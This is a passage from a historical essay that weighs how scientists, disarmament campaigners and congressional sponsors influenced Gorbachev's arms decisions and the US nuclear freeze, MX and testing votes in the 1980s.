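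Von Hippel gives the committee much of the credit for this. Zubok is more doubtful. He cites hints from two Soviet officials that Velikhov's commission on whether to build a Soviet SDI equivocated. He also notes that Soviet weapons designers had been working on an asymmetric response since 1983, on the orders of Andropov and his defence minister, and that they estimated it would cost a tenth as much as the American programme. The physicists seem to have strengthened a case that military engineers were also making.

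The Pugwash conferences had brought Soviet and Western scientists together since 1957, and two of the Soviet physicists who attended became important advocates of the 1972 treaty. Velikhov inherited their positions. Doctors had their own channel in International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. Its co-presidents were Bernard Lown, an American, and Evgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist who treated the Kremlin's leaders. Lown addressed Gorbachev on behalf of the doctors at a large Moscow forum in February 1987. The physicians had excellent access, but they are harder to connect with a particular Soviet decision than the physicists are.

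The mass movement in the United States may also have mattered by changing how Gorbachev's circle saw America. In an interview in *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa 2019), Von Hippel says he believes that Soviet officials had thought the military-industrial complex ran the country, and that the freeze campaign showed them an opposing force that might make negotiations possible. This is one well-placed participant's impression, but if it is right, the campaign's existence helped Gorbachev's advisers, whatever they thought of its proposal.

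### Tanks, and who was using whom

NATO justified its nuclear weapons in Europe partly by the size of the Soviet tank armies, so nuclear disarmament there would be easier if those armies looked less threatening. The West European researchers Anders Boserup in Denmark, Robert Neild in Britain and Albrecht von Müller in West Germany argued for "non-offensive defence", in which armies would keep weapons that could stop an invasion and give up those they needed to launch one. Kokoshin attended their Pugwash discussions. In October 1987 the three researchers and von Hippel wrote to Gorbachev proposing equal levels of tanks, artillery and strike aircraft, well below what the weaker side then had. Gorbachev replied within about a month that their proposal was very close to his own understanding.

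*Beyond pleasant lunches* (Knight, 2026) traces the work of another researcher, Lutz Unterseher of Bonn. In January 1987 a Soviet embassy attaché, who turned out to work for the KGB, took Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers. Unterseher agreed because he relied only on open sources and wanted Moscow to read his work. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista interviewed Kokoshin in 1990 and concluded that he had been particularly influenced by Unterseher's work. Knight admits he can only guess how the ideas travelled from Kokoshin to Gorbachev.

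In September 1988 Forsberg, the founder of the freeze campaign, brought a group of American experts to Moscow, and they suggested that Gorbachev begin by withdrawing 1,000 tanks. That December he told the United Nations that he would withdraw 50,000 soldiers and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without waiting for NATO to act.

The political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, whom Knight quotes, found that even civilian Soviet experts had been quite hostile to alternative defence, and that their publications turned sympathetic only after Gorbachev came to power. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and needed a respectable theory of how to do it, so the merit of the Western ideas does not fully explain why they were adopted. Kokoshin and a general named Valentin Larionov also revived the writings of Aleksandr Svechin, a Soviet general of the 1920s who had argued for defensive strategy. Knight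 thinks they did this because officers who had fought the Germans would not want to learn defence from a German.

Von Hippel knew that the reformers were using him too. On the way to address Gorbachev in February 1987, he shared a car with Kokoshin, a Soviet adviser, who urged him to say more about non-offensive defence and helped him draft the sentences. Gorbachev then heard Kokoshin's views from von Hippel, who chaired the Federation of American Scientists, a small organisation.

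### The moratorium on nuclear tests

Outsiders did the most in the dispute over testing. On 30 July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. The halt would last until the end of the year, and longer if the United States joined in. He may have been thinking of 1958, when Nikita Khrushchev stopped Soviet tests and President Eisenhower followed some months later.

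Reagan's administration refused to join the moratorium. Its officials said the Soviet Union had just finished testing a new generation of warheads, while the United States still had to test its own for the MX and submarine-launched Trident II missiles. The administration also wanted to test X-ray lasers, powered by nuclear explosions, for missile defence. Officials also said nobody could verify a moratorium and suggested the Soviets might be cheating with small explosions at their main test site, in Kazakhstan.

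Velikhov thought someone other than the US government might verify the moratorium. He raised this with von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, and von Hippel looked for candidates. Three groups came to a workshop in Moscow the following May. Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international association of legislators, could not take part unless the United States joined the moratorium. A seismologist from the US Geological Survey was interested, but the administration would not let his agency participate. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, which raised $1 million from foundations while a volunteer from the University of Colorado recruited the seismologists. By July they had portable instruments running on a granite outcrop about 200 kilometres from the test site.

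They moved faster than the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev had Velikhov explain the project to the Politburo, where hardliners strongly objected to letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities when the United States had offered nothing in return. After the meeting Gorbachev suggested dropping the project. Velikhov later told von Hippel that he had replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there."

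That same July, Velikhov brought von Hippel to lecture Gorbachev on verification. Opponents of a test ban had warned that the Soviet Union could hide a test inside an earthquake. Von Hippel showed a recording that instruments in Norway had made in 1979, when 500 tons of chemical explosive went off at the Kazakh site, 4,000 kilometres away, during a strong earthquake near the Aleutian Islands. The earthquake drowned out the explosion in the ordinary trace, but most of the earthquake's signal was at low frequencies. When the seismologists kept only vibrations of about 3 to 5 cycles a second, the explosion stood out clearly. Gorbachev reacted with reserve. The meeting was on the front page of Pravda the next day, which was probably what Velikhov wanted.

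Congressman Edward Markey displayed the first NRDC recording in the House of Representatives. American instruments were now on Soviet soil, whereas negotiations on an underground test ban had failed in 1962 partly because Kennedy wanted at least five or six on-site inspections a year and Khrushchev would allow no more than two or three. The House passed a resolution urging the United States to join a one-year testing halt if Moscow accepted on-site inspections, but the administration still refused. In a memo that October, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*, Shultz told Reagan that they would "convince Gorbachev of the wisdom of our step-by-step approach". Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times but ended it in February 1987, after eighteen months during which the United States had kept testing. Congress did not force a halt to American tests until 1992.

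Evangelista credits the disarmament movement with the idea of the test moratorium and, even more, with Gorbachev's decision to continue it after the Americans refused to join. The second claim has better support. Gorbachev could have taken the idea from Khrushchev without any foreign help, but by the summer of 1986 he had an audience of Western scientists and legislators, and resuming tests would have disappointed them. The moratorium still never became bilateral, because the movement's powerful ally in Moscow had no counterpart in Washington who could order a halt to American tests. The movement had more success in getting the Soviet Union to accept inspection. In 1987 Velikhov arranged for American congressmen and journalists to see a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 ABM Treaty, and Moscow offered to dismantle it the next year.

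### An abolition plan from the General Staff

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000. In the first of three stages, lasting five to eight years, the two superpowers would halve their strategic weapons and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. Shultz told the White House that the plan was "very different from anything we have seen before", according to the Office of the Historian.

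The plan was the work of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and not of any of the scientists. He started on it in secret in the spring of 1985 with a few military experts, and brought in Georgy Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister. They had a draft by midsummer but waited to present it until Gorbachev was likely to accept it. Their chance came after the Geneva summit, where Gorbachev discovered that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. A general took the draft to Gorbachev, who was on holiday by the Black Sea, and he approved it.

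Savranskaya and Blanton think the marshal's aims were fairly transparent. In a Europe without nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would have the stronger army and would no longer face the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets within minutes and which Gorbachev once described as "a gun pressed to our temple". Anatoly Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy assistant the next month, wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race no matter what, but later came to regard the plan as mostly military propaganda.

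According to Gorbachev's biographer Andrei Grachev, whose account the National Security Archive summarises, accepting the plan let Gorbachev "trap" the military into supporting deep cuts of every kind. The generals could hardly denounce part of a programme they had drafted themselves, though they had probably never expected anyone to hold them to it. As with the zero option in Washington, officials had written a sweeping proposal for tactical reasons, and a leader who meant it then used it against them.

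Three months later the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded. According to Zubok, this was when Soviet leaders began to see disarmament as a moral duty as well as a useful policy. The accident discredited the heroic image of Soviet nuclear technology, and for the first time the authorities let newspapers debate nuclear dangers seriously. Gorbachev soon told the visiting Richard Nixon that a weaker country could destroy a stronger one by setting off all its warheads on its own soil, a danger the fallout had impressed on him more forcefully than any campaigner had.

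### The package at Reykjavik

The remaining obstacle was SDI. Even before Gorbachev took a position, the Politburo was divided. One group wanted to concentrate on the missiles, where agreement was most likely. The other, led by the General Staff and Gromyko, thought an arms race in space was the greater danger. Gorbachev wavered between them. "Maybe we should just stop being afraid of the SDI!" he told the Politburo on 24 March 1986, according to Chernyaev's notes. He argued that the American arms industry was counting on Soviet fear to exhaust the Soviet Union. That summer he promised to support a group of military experts who, against the wishes of the military establishment, wanted to trade the SS-20s for the Pershings.

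For the Reykjavik summit that October, however, Gorbachev prepared a single package. He would offer to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy missiles that most worried the Americans, and to scrap medium-range missiles in Europe without counting the British and French arsenals, but only if the United States restricted SDI. He told his colleagues that if the talks failed, we "will be pulled into an arms race that is beyond our capabilities". According to the Hoover Institution's reading of the documents, he and Chernyaev overrode important institutions while drafting this position, but the Politburo then approved it in a resolution that he probably could not go beyond in Iceland.

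The Americans arrived in Reykjavik with no new initiatives. Shultz had assured Reagan that the Soviets were talking from "our script". In two days the leaders agreed on more disarmament than all their predecessors combined. They "almost achieved a deal" on abolishing nuclear weapons (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006, *The Reykjavik File*), but Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. Zubok thinks that the package of Soviet proposals guaranteed the deadlock, and that the summit would have ended well if Gorbachev had asked only for a treaty on medium-range missiles.

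The Politburo met on 14 October. According to the working notes, published by the National Security Archive as *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU*, Gorbachev began by pointing out that the members already had a draft resolution, so he was not asking them an open question. He said that Reykjavik had raised disarmament to a new level, and he dwelt on the summit's effect on world opinion and the peace movements. He also promised the armed forces that he would not touch their budget and would keep pacifism out of their ranks. Members who had favoured a separate treaty on medium-range missiles now agreed that the package had been right.

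### Dropping the link to SDI

Within five months Gorbachev abandoned his SDI conditions for a deal on medium-range missiles. He proposed a separate agreement on those missiles in February 1987, and the INF Treaty followed in December.

The scientists' claim to have influenced this decision rests largely on the events of two weeks in February 1987. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident, had returned from exile in December 1986 with Gorbachev's permission. On 11 February, von Hippel and Jeremy Stone, the director of the FAS, visited him at his Moscow flat. Stone argued that the Soviet Union should ignore SDI and accept the deep cuts on offer, since it could overcome any American defence at far lower cost. Sakharov already agreed, but he kept returning to the subject because he expected to have to defend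 this position. Three days later he defended it publicly at Velikhov's forum. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent Gorbachev a memorandum recommending that he separate arms cuts from SDI. Gorbachev agreed by the end of the month.

The KGB had bugged the flat, and its chairman sent Gorbachev a transcript of the conversation. When the transcript came to light after the Soviet Union collapsed, parts of it were underlined, presumably by Gorbachev. Von Hippel and Kurokawa report that the underlined parts were mostly facts about the balance of forces, so although the transcript proves that the argument reached him, it doesn't prove that the argument changed his mind.

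Less idealistic people were telling him the same thing. According to a National Security Archive (2019) summary, American visitors including Henry Kissinger told Akhromeyev that progress was impossible while Moscow insisted on its package. In *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), Reagan called the package a "major step backward", aimed at killing SDI. Gorbachev had failed to persuade Reagan in person to accept it, and the Pershings would stay in West Germany as long as Moscow held to it.

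The failure at Reykjavik was probably enough to make Gorbachev reconsider, and the scientists made the alternative look safe. Velikhov, Sagdeev and their American friends had been explaining for more than three years why SDI would not work, and then the most respected physicist in the country said so in front of an international audience. Western public opinion had a weaker, less direct influence. Von Hippel points out that an increasingly sceptical Congress had confined SDI to research and development and rejected the administration's looser reading of the 1972 treaty, which made the programme less frightening to Moscow. But the critics who persuaded Congress were mostly other scientists.

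### Could he have done anything else?

The usual rival explanation is that Gorbachev had no choice. The Soviet economy was stagnant, and the military took between 15 and 25 percent of its output, by the estimates Knight gives. Gorbachev's warning before Reykjavik that the country was at the limit of its capabilities supports this view, because he was speaking to colleagues in private.

But the timing fits poorly with a budget motive. Zubok places the serious budget crisis at the end of 1988, a year after the INF Treaty, and after Reykjavik Gorbachev told the Politburo to leave military spending alone. If he had only wanted to save money, he could have skipped a Soviet SDI, as his engineers advised, and kept the SS-20s he had already paid for. American pressure is an even less likely explanation for his concessions. Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that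 "Reagan's belligerence backfired", because before 1985 it had led Moscow to dig in for a long confrontation. Holloway calls the popular idea that SDI ended the Cold War "quite misleading".

Economic strain did make some change likely. Yuri Slezkine, another contributor to *Forty Years After*, thinks that some reforms would have come no matter who was in charge, and that the rest depended on Gorbachev. Georgi Shakhnazarov, one of Gorbachev's advisers, thought that if the Politburo had picked one of the old guard in March 1985, the Soviet Union would have reformed its economy on the Chinese model while the arms race continued and the missile confrontation in Europe grew worse. He was not a neutral judge, but China did reform its economy without giving up its nuclear weapons, so economic reform does not require disarmament.

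Zubok finds the explanation in Gorbachev himself. Gorbachev first wanted disarmament because he needed calm abroad to rebuild the country, and after Chernobyl he came to see it as part of remaking the world order, which Zubok calls a "messianic utopianism". Zubok accepts that Western scientists helped, as did foreign leaders such as François Mitterrand, who urged Gorbachev not to write Reagan off, but he argues that Gorbachev was looking for such ideas before anyone brought them to him. This agrees with Risse-Kappen's findings about the defence experts. Holloway similarly objects to the emphasis on foreign statesmen, because Gorbachev's serious conversations with them began only in 1983 and can't explain why he was so ready to listen.

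### Hard to enter, quick to act

*The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) offers the best account of why the outsiders mattered anyway. Evangelista argues that foreign activists and their local partners have very few ways to reach policymakers in a centralised state, but if they convince the leader, he can turn their proposal into policy without assembling a coalition for it. In a decentralised state such as the United States, they can reach policymakers in many ways but face a long struggle to get a policy adopted. He tests the argument on the cases of nuclear testing and missile defence, and finds that the disarmament community had considerable success with both.

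Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests by announcing it, whereas American supporters of a test ban had a majority in the House and still waited years. He had similar freedom in negotiating the treaty on medium-range missiles. In April 1987, while meeting Shultz, he gave up the Oka, a missile with a tested range of 450 kilometres that the treaty didn't formally cover, and his generals were appalled. The next month a young West German landed a light aircraft in Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to get rid of his defence minister, and by the end of 1988 he had replaced the entire top level of the military command, which no American president could have done to overcome opposition to a treaty.

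An adviser with access to a leader still has to convince him, as an older episode shows. In 1958 Sakharov, then working on the bomb, had the same kind of access that Velikhov later had, in an even more centralised state. He tried to talk Khrushchev out of a series of large atmospheric tests, having calculated that every megaton exploded in the air would eventually give about 10,000 people cancers and other disorders. Khrushchev wanted to impress the Americans and dismissed his appeal. Three years later the Soviet Union set off the largest explosion in history, at more than 50 megatons.

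Some of the evidence doesn't fit Evangelista's argument well. Gorbachev would have cancelled the seismic monitoring after one bad Politburo meeting if the Americans had not already unpacked. At Reykjavik he seems to have felt bound by a resolution. Velikhov asked in 1987 to open a suspected laser weapons site to inspection but had to wait until 1989, when visitors found lasers so weak that an American weapons expert called them toys. Zubok also argues that disarmament faced no serious opposition in the Politburo. If so, Gorbachev sometimes moved quickly because his colleagues agreed with him, and the structure of the state explains less than it appears to.

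Evangelista also argues that when Soviet politics opened up after 1989, disarmament campaigners could promote their policies far more freely but became less effective at getting the government to carry them out.

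## What did the congressional sponsors of the freeze deliver?

Evangelista's argument about decentralised states describes the American freeze campaign well. The campaign won support in Congress almost at once but took much longer to get results there. By April 1982, a month after the first resolution, 19 senators and 122 representatives supported the freeze, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982). The sponsors lost their first attempt in the House by two votes, won there the next year with a nonbinding text, and then lost in the Senate. Congress did halve the planned force of MX missiles, and in 1992 it stopped American nuclear tests, but it did both through funding legislation.

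### Four sponsors

Mark Hatfield, a Republican senator from Oregon, was the first of the sponsors to support a freeze. As a junior naval officer, he had visited Hiroshima soon after the bombing. In 1979, while the Senate was considering SALT II, he proposed an amendment calling for a US-Soviet freeze on the deployment of strategic nuclear weapons. Maar reports that the amendment intrigued the activist Randall Kehler, who later organised the western Massachusetts ballot campaign of 1980.

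Edward Kennedy was slow to support a nuclear freeze. At the 1980 Democratic convention, one of his own delegates wrote a minority report calling for much the same thing as the later freeze resolution, and Kennedy's staff decided to stay away from it. Helen Caldicott, the president of Physicians for Social Responsibility, once spent months trying to meet him about a freeze. Boston magazine's *The Making of the Remaking of Edward M. Kennedy* describes how he changed his mind. At a community college in January 1982, a woman who had given up a day's work asked him why there couldn't be a nuclear freeze, and people at other meetings kept asking the same thing. Back in Washington, he swore at an aide who was slow with the briefing paper, then asked past and present officials why a freeze could not work. He said the arms control experts had no good answer to "why not?"

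Kennedy also stood to gain. Paul Tsongas, the other senator from Massachusetts, called it "a tremendous coup" for Kennedy to attach his name to the issue. Kennedy's aides worried that another senator would reach the floor first, and Tsongas was already outlining his own version. The movement would have had a Senate sponsor in 1982 without Kennedy, though a much less famous one. Hatfield was probably harder to replace. Three other Republicans, Nancy Kassebaum, John Chafee and Charles Mathias, turned Kennedy down before Hatfield agreed.

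In the House the sponsors were Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Silvio Conte, a Republican who represented the western end of the state, where voters had first approved the freeze. Markey's office worked closely with the campaign. The Reagan Library's folder *Nuclear Freeze (1 of 16)* holds a copy of the freeze lobby's plan for early 1983, which conservative opponents had obtained and circulated in Congress. One of them, Phyllis Schlafly, presented it as a scandal that an aide to Markey belonged to the group of lobbyists who met every Monday to plan strategy. Campaigners want this kind of access from an ally.

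### Two resolutions for a freeze

The resolution that Kennedy and Hatfield introduced on 10 March 1982 called for the two superpowers, as an immediate objective, to decide "when and how" to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze on testing, producing and further deploying nuclear weapons and their delivery systems. The two sides would then negotiate major reductions, through annual percentage cuts or an equally effective method. Each might, for example, scrap 5 or 7 percent of its warheads a year and choose which ones to give up. The Federation of American Scientists, which endorsed the resolution, expected the first agreement to be a "negotiator's pause" of about five years, with a review at the end.

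The rival Jackson-Warner resolution called for reductions first, then a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels of forces". Its preamble called the existing imbalance destabilising, so anyone who signed was endorsing the view that the Soviet Union was ahead and should cut more. The resolution didn't specify which weapons or activities the freeze would cover.

*Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for members of Congress (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), traced the dispute to this question of who was ahead. Each side could cite figures. The United States had more warheads (about 9,000 to 7,000) and more accurate land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had more launchers, larger missiles and a more recently modernised force.

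Reagan endorsed the Jackson-Warner approach on 31 March. After that, as Lowenthal and Freedman noticed, members of Congress argued less about whether to have a freeze than about whether it should come before or after reductions. A member could support "a freeze" and still vote for every weapon Reagan wanted. The Federation had recognised the attempt to co-opt the word, but it predicted that the administration's early complaints about the freeze had made it politically impossible for the administration to co-opt the freeze itself. Within four months, the House showed that this prediction was too optimistic.

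### From 204–202 to 278–149

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a freeze resolution by 28 votes to 8 on 23 June 1982. The lead sponsor was the committee's chairman, the Wisconsin Democrat Clement Zablocki. The resolution called for the strategic arms talks to produce a freeze followed by reductions, and for the United States to approve SALT II promptly. The Republican-led Senate Foreign Relations Committee had already approved its own resolution, which commended Reagan's proposal for the talks and left out the word "freeze". In September, a Judiciary subcommittee concluded that even this Senate resolution was an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power.

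On 5 August William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, offered the House a substitute that called for sharp reductions to equal levels first and a freeze afterward. The House adopted it by 204 to 202, with 53 Democrats voting for it and 27 Republicans against. A motion to send the resolution back to committee then failed, and the House passed the amended text by 273 to 125. At least 69 of the 273 had not voted for Broomfield's substitute. Perhaps they thought it better than nothing, or wanted to tell their voters they had supported a freeze.

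Kennedy called the narrow defeat a victory, and the elections that November strengthened his side. Freeze measures won in 25 of the 28 states and localities that Lowenthal and Freedman counted, and the Democrats gained 26 seats in the House. In the new Congress, Markey and Conte reintroduced their text and Zablocki introduced another. The lobbyists planned to get the Markey-Conte wording into the committee's resolution "without limitations or qualifications".

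Republicans led by Henry Hyde of Illinois kept the House debating the freeze resolution for 42 hours on six different days, according to Mackay's *The nuclear freeze resolution*. Much of the argument was about whether the resolution would bind the president, and its sponsors gave inconsistent answers. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, compared embracing the resolution to embracing "50 pounds of jello". In March, the sponsors narrowly defeated an amendment that would have let Reagan choose between negotiating a freeze and negotiating his own reductions. *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*, a contemporary press report, recorded the vote as 215 to 209.

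On 4 May 1983 the sponsors of the freeze lost a vote on an amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat, by 221 to 203. The House then passed the freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

### What the amendment changed, and why nobody was bound

Under the original demand, the freeze would continue for both sides even if the talks on reductions stalled. The Levitas amendment required the reductions to follow within a "reasonable specified period of time", which the negotiators would set. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, supporters and opponents agreed the freeze would end if the reductions did not follow in time.

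A government that disliked the freeze could therefore escape it by refusing to compromise on reductions. This was a realistic worry in 1983. Reagan's proposal for the strategic talks would have limited land-based warheads to half of each side's remaining ballistic missile warheads, and most of the Soviet Union's were on land. In a statement the day after the vote, Reagan called the amendment "especially welcome" but still refused to support the resolution (Reagan Library, 1983).

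The sponsors said they had kept the central principle, a freeze before reductions. This was partly fair, because some of their own supporters had expected only a five-year agreement to begin with. But an automatic expiry lets whichever side wants to build more weapons wait for the freeze to end, whereas a review after five years puts pressure on both governments to extend it.

Even without the amendment, the resolution would not have stopped any weapon. It had to pass both houses to become law, and Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed it. The 278 House votes in favour were seven short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto on that day's turnout. Even as law, the resolution would have given American negotiators a list of objectives, and the Soviet Union would still have had to agree to them. Leonid Brezhnev had offered in May 1982 to freeze the number of strategic weapons as soon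 as talks began and to limit their modernisation, but his offer was narrower than the freeze in the American resolutions.

The final text also had a long list of exceptions, which the roll-call database Voteview summarises in *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983). Until the two countries ratified an agreement, the resolution would not prevent the United States from modernising and deploying its weapons or carrying out NATO's 1979 decision. Under an agreement, each side could still replace old weapons one for one with others of the same type. Lowenthal and Freedman had calculated that a real freeze would affect at least $14.47 billion of the $23.1 billion that Reagan requested for strategic forces in 1983, but the resolution cut none of this money.

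Kennedy had told Boston magazine in 1982 that the freeze "will be passed in the Senate". On 31 October 1983 he offered it as an amendment to a bill raising the federal debt limit, which Congress could not easily refuse to pass. Robert Dole moved to table the amendment, which would kill it without a direct vote, and the Senate agreed by 58 to 40, as Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* (1983) records. Forty votes was about twice the number of senators who had backed the freeze in the spring of 1982, but well short of a majority.

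### The money for the MX

Members could vote for the resolution without giving anything up, but Congress had to fund the MX every year. The MX was a large land-based missile with ten warheads. Its supporters said the United States needed it because more accurate Soviet missiles could now destroy the existing Minuteman missiles in their silos. The MX would be open to the same attack in a silo, so President Carter had planned to move 200 of them among thousands of desert shelters. Reagan dropped that plan and in November 1982 proposed "Dense Pack", which would place 100 missiles so close together that the first Soviet warheads to explode would destroy the ones arriving behind them.

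The House had voted for MX production that July. On 2 December its Appropriations Committee split 26 to 26 on an amendment to remove the money, so the money stayed in the bill, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reagan plan for MX wins a House committee vote*. Five days later Joseph Addabbo, a New York Democrat, proposed the cut to the full House and won by 245 to 176. Fifty Republicans voted against Reagan, who called the vote "a grave mistake". Time's *Dense Pack Gets Blasted* judged that the most effective speech came from Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat known for championing military spending, who took one minute to say that Dense Pack would be useless by the time it was ready.

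*The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credited the freeze movement with the first successful rebellion against a major weapons programme in American history. The movement probably helped. But between the July and December votes, Reagan announced the Dense Pack basing plan, which many military experts disliked, and the freeze did well in a national election. The vote alone can't show how much each mattered. The rebellion was also limited. The House removed $988 million for the first five missiles but kept $2.5 billion for research and development, and Congress as a whole only withheld the production money until the administration found a better basing plan.

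The administration soon returned with one. A presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, recommended putting 100 MXs in existing Minuteman silos and developing a smaller, single-warhead missile. The House endorsed the commission's recommendations on 24 May 1983, twenty days after passing the freeze. On 1 November, the day after the Senate tabled Kennedy's amendment, Addabbo tried to strike $2.2 billion for the MX and lost 217 to 208, a result that NZPA-Reuter's *MX win for Reagan* called an important victory for the president. The freeze had received 278 votes in May, so at least seventy of its supporters did not vote to stop the missile in November.

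But the opponents kept the margins thin and made the administration come back for more votes. An October 1984 law withheld the next 21 missiles until Reagan sent Congress a report and both houses voted again. In March 1985 he told Congress that he needed the missiles as leverage in the arms talks then resuming in Geneva. The House agreed by 219 to 213, with 61 Democrats on his side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*. Other Democrats blamed Les Aspin, the new chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, who they said had promised them the year before to vote against the MX in 1985.

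Two months later Sam Nunn, the Senate's most influential Democrat on defence, proposed a ceiling of 40 deployed missiles. Reagan reluctantly offered 50, Nunn accepted, and the Senate voted for it by a wide margin (Los Angeles Times, *The MX Vs. Readiness*, 1985). By September Caspar Weinberger was telling Congress that the Pentagon had "no problem" with 50. Congress would not pay to deploy more unless Reagan found a better place for them than the old silos. He next planned to put the missiles on trains, but the trains never went into service. In 1989, 50 missiles were on alert, carrying 500 warheads.

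Accounts of this fight give very different numbers of missiles because some include all the missiles the Air Force planned to buy and others only those it planned to put in silos. It planned to buy many more than it would deploy because it also needed missiles for test flights and spares.

| Missiles | What the number refers to |
|---|---|
| 200 | Deployment under Carter's plan, often compared with the final 50 |
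| 226 | Total purchase that Reagan's administration planned in 1982 |
| 100 | Deployment that Reagan wanted |
| 5 | First production missiles, whose funding the House removed in December 1982 |
| 42 | Missiles Congress had funded by April 1985 |
| 48 | Additional missiles Reagan requested for the 1986 budget year |
| 50 | Ceiling on deployment from 1985 |

Congress halved the MX force that Reagan had planned to deploy. Addabbo, Bennett and Nunn led this fight, and none of them was among the four freeze sponsors. Bennett and Nunn objected mainly to paying for missiles that a Soviet attack could destroy in their silos. But the freeze lobby helped them. In its plan for 1983, SANE, one of the older disarmament groups, ranked stopping the MX first among its priorities and the freeze third.

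### The money for testing

Supporters of a test ban also tried to limit nuclear testing through the budget. In August 1986, while Gorbachev's moratorium was still in force, the House voted 234 to 155 to withhold funding for a year from nuclear tests larger than one kiloton, provided the Soviet Union observed the same limit and accepted monitoring. Patricia Schroeder of Colorado and Richard Gephardt of Missouri, both Democrats, helped lead the effort. The Senate had not agreed to the measure, and in October, as Reagan prepared to leave for Reykjavik, House Democrats dropped it to avoid weakening him there. In exchange, he promised to seek the Senate's approval of two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. The House voted for similar limits in each of the next two years, but the Senate refused them.

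Hatfield finally succeeded in 1992, working with two Democrats, James Exon of Nebraska and George Mitchell, the Senate majority leader. They attached a section to the 1993 energy and water funding bill. The section halted all American nuclear tests until 1 July 1993. The government could then carry out at most fifteen tests, mainly to check the safety of its warheads, until the end of September 1996. After that it could not test unless another country did.

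President Bush opposed these limits but signed the bill on 2 October 1992. The bill also funded a huge particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, and the presidential election was a month away. The last US test before the halt took place on 23 September. Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, conducted none of the fifteen permitted tests, and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The Senate rejected the treaty three years later.

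The 1992 law achieved what the 1983 resolution could not because it restricted American officials directly instead of waiting for negotiations. It halted American nuclear tests unilaterally, with an exception if another country resumed testing. But testing was only one of the freeze's three parts. The United States could still produce and deploy nuclear weapons, though by then it was doing much less of both.

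Hatfield deserves much of the credit. He had wanted a freeze before there was a campaign for one, he kept working on it after it stopped drawing crowds and press coverage, and by 1992 he was the senior Republican on the committee that wrote the spending bills. But he had wanted to stop testing throughout the 1980s and could not get a halt through the Senate. By 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, Russia was continuing the moratorium Gorbachev had announced in October 1991, and France had stopped testing too. With no Soviet arsenal to keep up with, the case for testing new warheads was much weaker.

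### Did the sponsors weaken the freeze?

Meyer's argument about American institutions suggests that the sponsors harmed the movement by welcoming it. Once the freeze was a bill, its supporters had to make it acceptable to a majority of the House, and many members used it to express unhappiness with Reagan's arms control policy without wanting to stop any particular weapon. The campaign got a vote on its proposal, but the proposal no longer meant what it had in Forsberg's *Call*.

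Maar makes a similar argument based on the votes. He thinks Markey and Hatfield were probably sincere, but that many of their colleagues liked the idea of a freeze without being committed to it. He cites the support for the MX so soon after the freeze vote. He also objects that the resolution let the two governments decide "when and how" to stop.

That phrase was already in the Kennedy-Hatfield text of March 1982, before any opponent had offered an amendment. The movement's best-placed allies had turned Forsberg's call for the superpowers to stop into a request that they decide when to stop. Satellites could monitor deployments and missile tests, but a freeze on production would probably need inspectors on the ground, and negotiators would have had to work out rules for them. Leaving "how" open was therefore reasonable, but it is harder to see why a movement that wanted an immediate halt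 should have accepted "when".

Maar also describes how the campaign grew more professional. In California, supporters spent about $2 million on advertisements for their 1982 ballot measure and won with 52 percent. One activist complained that the money had not built a network that could produce a hundred letters at a moment's notice. Such a network might have helped a year later, when Addabbo's cut would have passed if five votes had changed.

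Wittner and Knopf would reply that this judges the sponsors by the fate of one resolution. The sponsors gave the movement floor votes, hearings, and people in Congress who knew how to write an amendment. They also gave the administration a reason to hurry into strategic arms talks. Lowenthal and Freedman recorded that by mid-May 1982 Reagan had even promised not to undercut existing strategic arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union did the same. That promise covered SALT II, which he had opposed.

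Control of the MX money gave Congress more bargaining power than the resolution did. In 1983 Aspin, Albert Gore and other moderate Democrats voted for the MX, and in return Reagan agreed to develop a small single-warhead missile and take a more flexible position in the strategic talks. Reagan needed their votes because so many other Democrats would not vote for the MX. This was an awkward success for the movement, because the moderates won a better negotiating position by voting for a missile it had been trying to stop.

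The reply to the co-optation argument is convincing on the resolution. The sponsors' text lost by two votes in 1982, they lost to the Levitas amendment by eighteen in 1983, and Kennedy never had more than forty votes in the Senate that year. No tactics would have got an unqualified freeze past the Senate and Reagan, so the concessions did not deprive the movement of a law it could otherwise have had. Meyer and Maar are more convincing on the MX. Because the campaign had made the resolution the main test of support, at least seventy representatives could vote for it in May and then decline to vote against the missile in November.

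## What happened when there was a sympathetic leader without a movement, or a movement without a leader?

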